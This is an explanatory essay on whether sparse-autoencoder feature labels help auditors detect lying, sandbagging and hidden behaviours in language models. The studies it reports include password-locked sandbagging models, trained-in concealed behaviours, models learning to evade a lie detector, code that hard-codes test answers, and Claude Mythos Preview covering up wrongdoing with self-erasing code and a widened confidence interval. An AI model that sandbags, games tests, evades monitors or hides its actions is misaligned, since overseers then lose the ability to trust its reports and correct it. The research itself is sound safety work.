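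DeLeeuw and colleagues list some exceptions in an appendix:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress three features at once | Occasionally no lie, but the text became much less coherent |
| Raise "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" | Guilty admissions that resembled public apologies |
| Raise "People falling for deception or trickery" | Lies in response to prompts that the model otherwise answered honestly |

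The last result suggests that at least one of the names had some connection with lying. But a search for "deception" would not have found the feature that produced the confessions.

The study is small. Each model played between 2 and 30 times, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. To explain the failures, they suggest that the labels may be wrong or that the model may produce lies through many features together, so that no single one controls them. Another possibility is that the model treated the lie as an ordinary move in a game, in which case an accurately labeled "deception" feature might not fire.

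The same paper reports more success without labels. The researchers gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and found that feature activations separated cases where it made the trade from cases where it refused. They suggest that the features capture patterns of ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". A simpler explanation is that only the responses that make a trade contain an order.

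### A lie detector built from names

If lying involves many features, a detector that combines them might work where single features fail. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built one as a side experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used about 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one pair, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer denies an incident recorded in the assistant's own log.

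Researchers selected 1,598 SAE features whose labels matched keywords related to deception. For each answer, they took the highest, lowest and average activation of each of these features, and trained a detector on 3,250 labelled examples. It had an AUROC of 0.903, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used the model's raw activations, with no SAE or feature labels, had an AUROC of 0.993.

An AUROC doesn't determine how many lies a detector catches. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of lies and truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width:

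`share of lies caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate))`

Here `Φ` gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and `Φ⁻¹` reverses it. The estimates are:

| Detector | Lies caught with 1% false alarms | Lies caught with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by name | 31% | 71% |
| Raw activations | 87% | 99% |

For raw activations, Cundy and Gleave report catching about 90% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, so the assumption seems reasonable there. If it also holds for the named features, the detector that uses them would catch most lies only if the auditor accepted many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, then at a false alarm rate of 1% this detector would flag 31 lies and 99 truthful answers, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

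The detector performs far better than guessing, but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct. The keywords used to search the labels include "evidence", "valid", "trust" and "juggle". Several are parts of words, such as "decept" and "hypocrit", so the search apparently matched fragments. If so, "lying" would also have found "multiplying", and "fib" would have found "fiber". The classifier then learned from known lies which features to use, so a feature with the wrong label could still help. A detector built from 1,598 randomly chosen features would be a good control, but the comparison was with raw activations.

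With only 300 examples, the raw activations still did much better than the named features, even though the names might be expected to help most when there are few known lies to learn from. This result is compatible with the failures in the game, because the named features can help to detect lies without each one being a detector of deception.

### The refusal feature in a model that never refused

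Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere organised between two teams. One team trained five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

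The investigators didn't use SAEs. After the contest, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to Cedar, Oak and the original Llama-3.3-70B from which both came. They gave each model 100 harmless instructions and counted how often a feature was among the ten strongest. A dash means that the feature was not among that model's ten most frequent:

| Label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
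|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful explanatory language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
| Should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |
| Step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 | – | – |

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the labels about errors, hedging and refusal could be weak evidence of sandbagging. The label about Indonesian and Malay doesn't fit that explanation. It may be wrong, or the feature may be a side effect of the training. The rules let the first team give its models harmless distracting habits, such as switching languages. Either way, an auditor who left this label out of a report would make the others look more convincing than they are.

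Results on the contest's own tests show how a false alarm could arise. For the original Llama, the feature with the highest total activation was "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request". Llama hadn't refused any of the tasks, and nobody had trained it to sandbag. The feature was not among its top 20 on harmless instructions, so it looked specific to testing. Its total activation was 320.7 in the original Llama and 143.5 in Oak, and it was not in Cedar's top ten. An auditor who ranked the three models by this feature would have wrongly put the original Llama first.

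Another of the original Llama's ten strongest features on these tests was labeled "Task list entries involving children's scheduled activities". A reader would dismiss that label because the tests covered subjects such as programming and logic. The refusal label may be just as wrong, but is harder to dismiss because refusal is relevant to sandbagging.

The researchers also looked for features whose labels matched what they expected. One, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed stronger when Cedar took the tests than when it was given harmless instructions, but its strength on those instructions was unusually low in Cedar. The feature's strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. In Oak, it was about the same with and without the password.

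Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been during the contest. They didn't apply SAEs to the three benign models, which came from other base models, so they couldn't estimate how often the method would wrongly flag a benign model. They suggest steering or ablating the suspicious features to see whether test performance changes. They got better results by training on a single correct answer, which requires no feature labels. This restored full performance on every test where a model was sandbagging, though it sometimes improved benign models too.

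### Whether labels help an investigator

One contest can't show how useful a tool is in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another flatters its users. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

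With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. SAE labels gave little benefit for any type of model, possibly because of how the researchers filtered them. To reduce noise, they kept only the tokens where a language model judged that the active features shared a theme. This makes the output easier to read, but labels that share a theme can still be wrong.

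SAEs helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of attempts to regulate AI, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. With SAEs, the agent saw labels about AI governance and criticism of government, then asked the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is a good use of labels, because the agent used them to decide what to ask and based its conclusion on the answers. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes in 16 runs.

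In another case, the agents had a relevant label but didn't know how to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One SAE feature had a label about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Steering caused false leads. The researchers tried a direction derived from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. It isn't an SAE feature, but its name is similarly reassuring. Models steered towards "honesty" often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The benchmark probably understates this problem, because a run succeeds if any one of the ten guesses is right, whereas a real auditor who made nine false accusations and one true one would struggle to persuade anyone.

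A more recent test used behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an agent to find odd responses to ordinary prompts and then edit the prompts to discover the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`.

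The researchers then gave a second model the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In one condition, this model could also choose tokens and read the labels of the 15 strongest SAE features at each. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 proposed edits:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
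| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

The labels helped none of the predictors, and they made Gemini clearly worse. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders didn't help either. The labels did influence the predictions. With Opus, they reversed 13% of the answers about edits that mattered and 8% of those about edits that didn't, mostly to "no effect".

One likely reason is that a label identifies a concept but not its effects. In the example, a label for "maximum values" would give the predictor only information it could already read in the code. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activation tools do better on models with planted behaviours because the training leaves traces of subjects that are absent from the conversation. The label about AI governance is probably an example. When the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, there may be no such trace to find.

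Poor labels could also explain some of the result. The Gemma labels came from Neuronpedia, and the manual check in *SAEVerbalizer* found that few features in a Gemma-3-27B SAE had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The experiment therefore tests the labels auditors have now, and more accurate labels might improve the result.

### Two cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic used feature labels to interpret real misconduct. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarises two episodes that appear in the card under the heading "Instances of covering up wrongdoing". In one, the model got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, the model had gained access to the correct answer to a task and widened a confidence interval so that its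 result would look less suspicious.

The features that fired in these episodes had labels about concealment, strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and rationalising theft. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words. For the first episode, it described "escalating excitement" while the audited model was building the workaround. Its descriptions of concealment included "cleanup to avoid detection".

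Different parts of the conclusion depend on different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | How much it depends on names |
|---|---|---|
| The code erased itself, and the interval became wider | The transcript and the files | Not at all |
| The model represented these acts as concealment | Feature labels and the verbaliser's text | Heavily, unless the model also wrote down its reasons |
| That representation caused the acts | An experiment that changes the features | No such experiment appears in Peiris's summary |

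The first row is serious even if every label is wrong. But programs often delete temporary files for innocent reasons, and a wide interval can reflect real uncertainty. The labels matter because they seem to rule out these explanations.

The verbaliser gives some support to the labels, since it doesn't use them. But the two methods aren't independent, because both read the same model's activations. If the activations represent the text of a script that hides evidence of its own actions, both methods might indicate concealment whatever the model's purpose was. Researchers could test this by checking whether the "concealment" feature also fires on ordinary clean-up scripts. They could also ablate the feature before the model writes the self-erasing code, and see whether the model still writes it.

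Peiris lists steering experiments in the system card for other misconduct, but none for the cover-ups. The available evidence therefore supports the claim that the model covered its tracks and makes it plausible that the model represented this as concealment, but it doesn't establish that the named features caused the behaviour.

### Emotions or situations

Anthropic also analysed Mythos Preview with its 171 emotion directions, such as "desperate" and "calm", which were derived from stories. Peiris argues that these directions may track the kind of situation the model is in. A story about desperation usually involves someone running out of options, so a direction made from such stories could represent either the feeling or the predicament.

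In one episode, the model tried to prove something that couldn't be proved. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activation along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. One could interpret this emotionally, with failure making the model desperate and the trick bringing relief. Peiris instead interprets the activations as tracking a change from having no way forward to having one, with neither feeling causing the cheating.

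Peiris also points to an apparent conflict within the system card. Desperation, a negative emotion, rises before the model cheats on a task. But in separate experiments on destructive actions, steering towards negative emotions made the model more careful, and steering towards positive ones made it more destructive. A "perfectionist" direction also made it more careful, although perfectionism is a personality trait, not an emotion. Peiris thinks all of these directions move the model into or out of a situation that calls for caution.

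These results don't decide the question. People often feel satisfied with a wrong proof until someone finds the error, so satisfaction at that point isn't strange. Different negative emotions can also have different effects, as fear and anger do in people. Peiris objects that this makes the emotional account hard to disprove, but the situational account has the same weakness, because almost any change in behaviour can be described as a response to a new situation. The two accounts may also overlap, since an emotion is partly a response to a situation.

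Peiris's main proposed test is to measure the emotion directions during the two cover-ups. If they stay flat while the concealment features fire strongly, the emotion directions can't measure something important. If they rise and fall with the concealment features, that supports the emotional account. The permissions episode is especially suitable because the verbaliser's language changed from excitement to strategy partway through.

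A flat result would be immediately useful because it would show Anthropic that a monitor for "desperation" could miss calm, deliberate concealment. It would be weaker evidence about what the directions mean. The test uses the concealment features as its standard, so any errors in their labels would affect the result. A flat result might also mean only that this piece of misconduct involved no strong emotion. Even if the two sets of measurements moved together, the emotion directions could still be tracking the situation.

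Peiris also suggests checking whether SAE features related to cheating fire before "desperate" rises. If they do, that would be evidence against desperation as the original cause, but timing alone couldn't show what the cause was. To find out, researchers would have to change one representation while holding the other fixed, for example by giving the model an easy way forward while keeping "desperate" high.

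### Current practice

Auditors need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describe using such tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its output doesn't mention this. Most of these findings come with caveats about the tools' reliability. A common view is that the tools are too unreliable to settle a question but can supply leads to test with other methods.

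Even the value of such leads is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested why a model misbehaved. In all four, Claude Opus could suggest the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool may still save time by pointing to the right guess among many, but before crediting it with a discovery, auditors should check whether someone without it would have made the same guess.

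Developers also have to be careful when using a monitor in training. Cundy and Gleave found that some models trained with the help of a lie detector became honest, while others learned to give false answers that the detector missed, with deception rates above 85% in some runs. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the training method and how far training let the model move from its starting point. An audit report should therefore state whether a detector influenced the model's training, because if it did, low readings could mean either that the model is honest or that it has learned to evade the detector.

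### What to publish beside each label

A reader of an audit report needs enough information to question a label without repeating the whole audit. The table shows what an entry could look like for the refusal feature in the sandbagging study:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature and source | Number 57634, from Goodfire's SAE on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B |
| Label and its author | "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", written automatically |
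| How the auditor found it | By ranking features by total activation on the tests, after the contest |
| Activating examples | Passages from the whole range of activation, with a link to the feature's page |
| Accuracy of the label | No score given; it needs one on ordinary text and on close negatives |
| Activity on harmless text | Outside the top 20 for the original Llama |
| Activity in other models | Lower in Oak, and outside Cedar's top ten |
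| What the model did | It never refused |
| Effect of changing the feature | Not tested; it needs ablation and several strengths of steering |
| Other strong features | The full top ten, including the one about children's activities |

If the auditor found features by searching their labels, the report should also give the search terms, the number of features found and the number that fired. One alarming label is much weaker evidence if the auditor looked at 500 features than if they looked at only one.

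When a feature doesn't fire, the most useful number is how often it fires on known cases. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 30% of lies and 1% of honest answers, and an auditor initially thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being a lie. If the feature doesn't fire, that probability falls only to about 7%. If the feature instead fired on 95% of lies, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether "no deception features fired" is strong evidence of honesty or almost no evidence.
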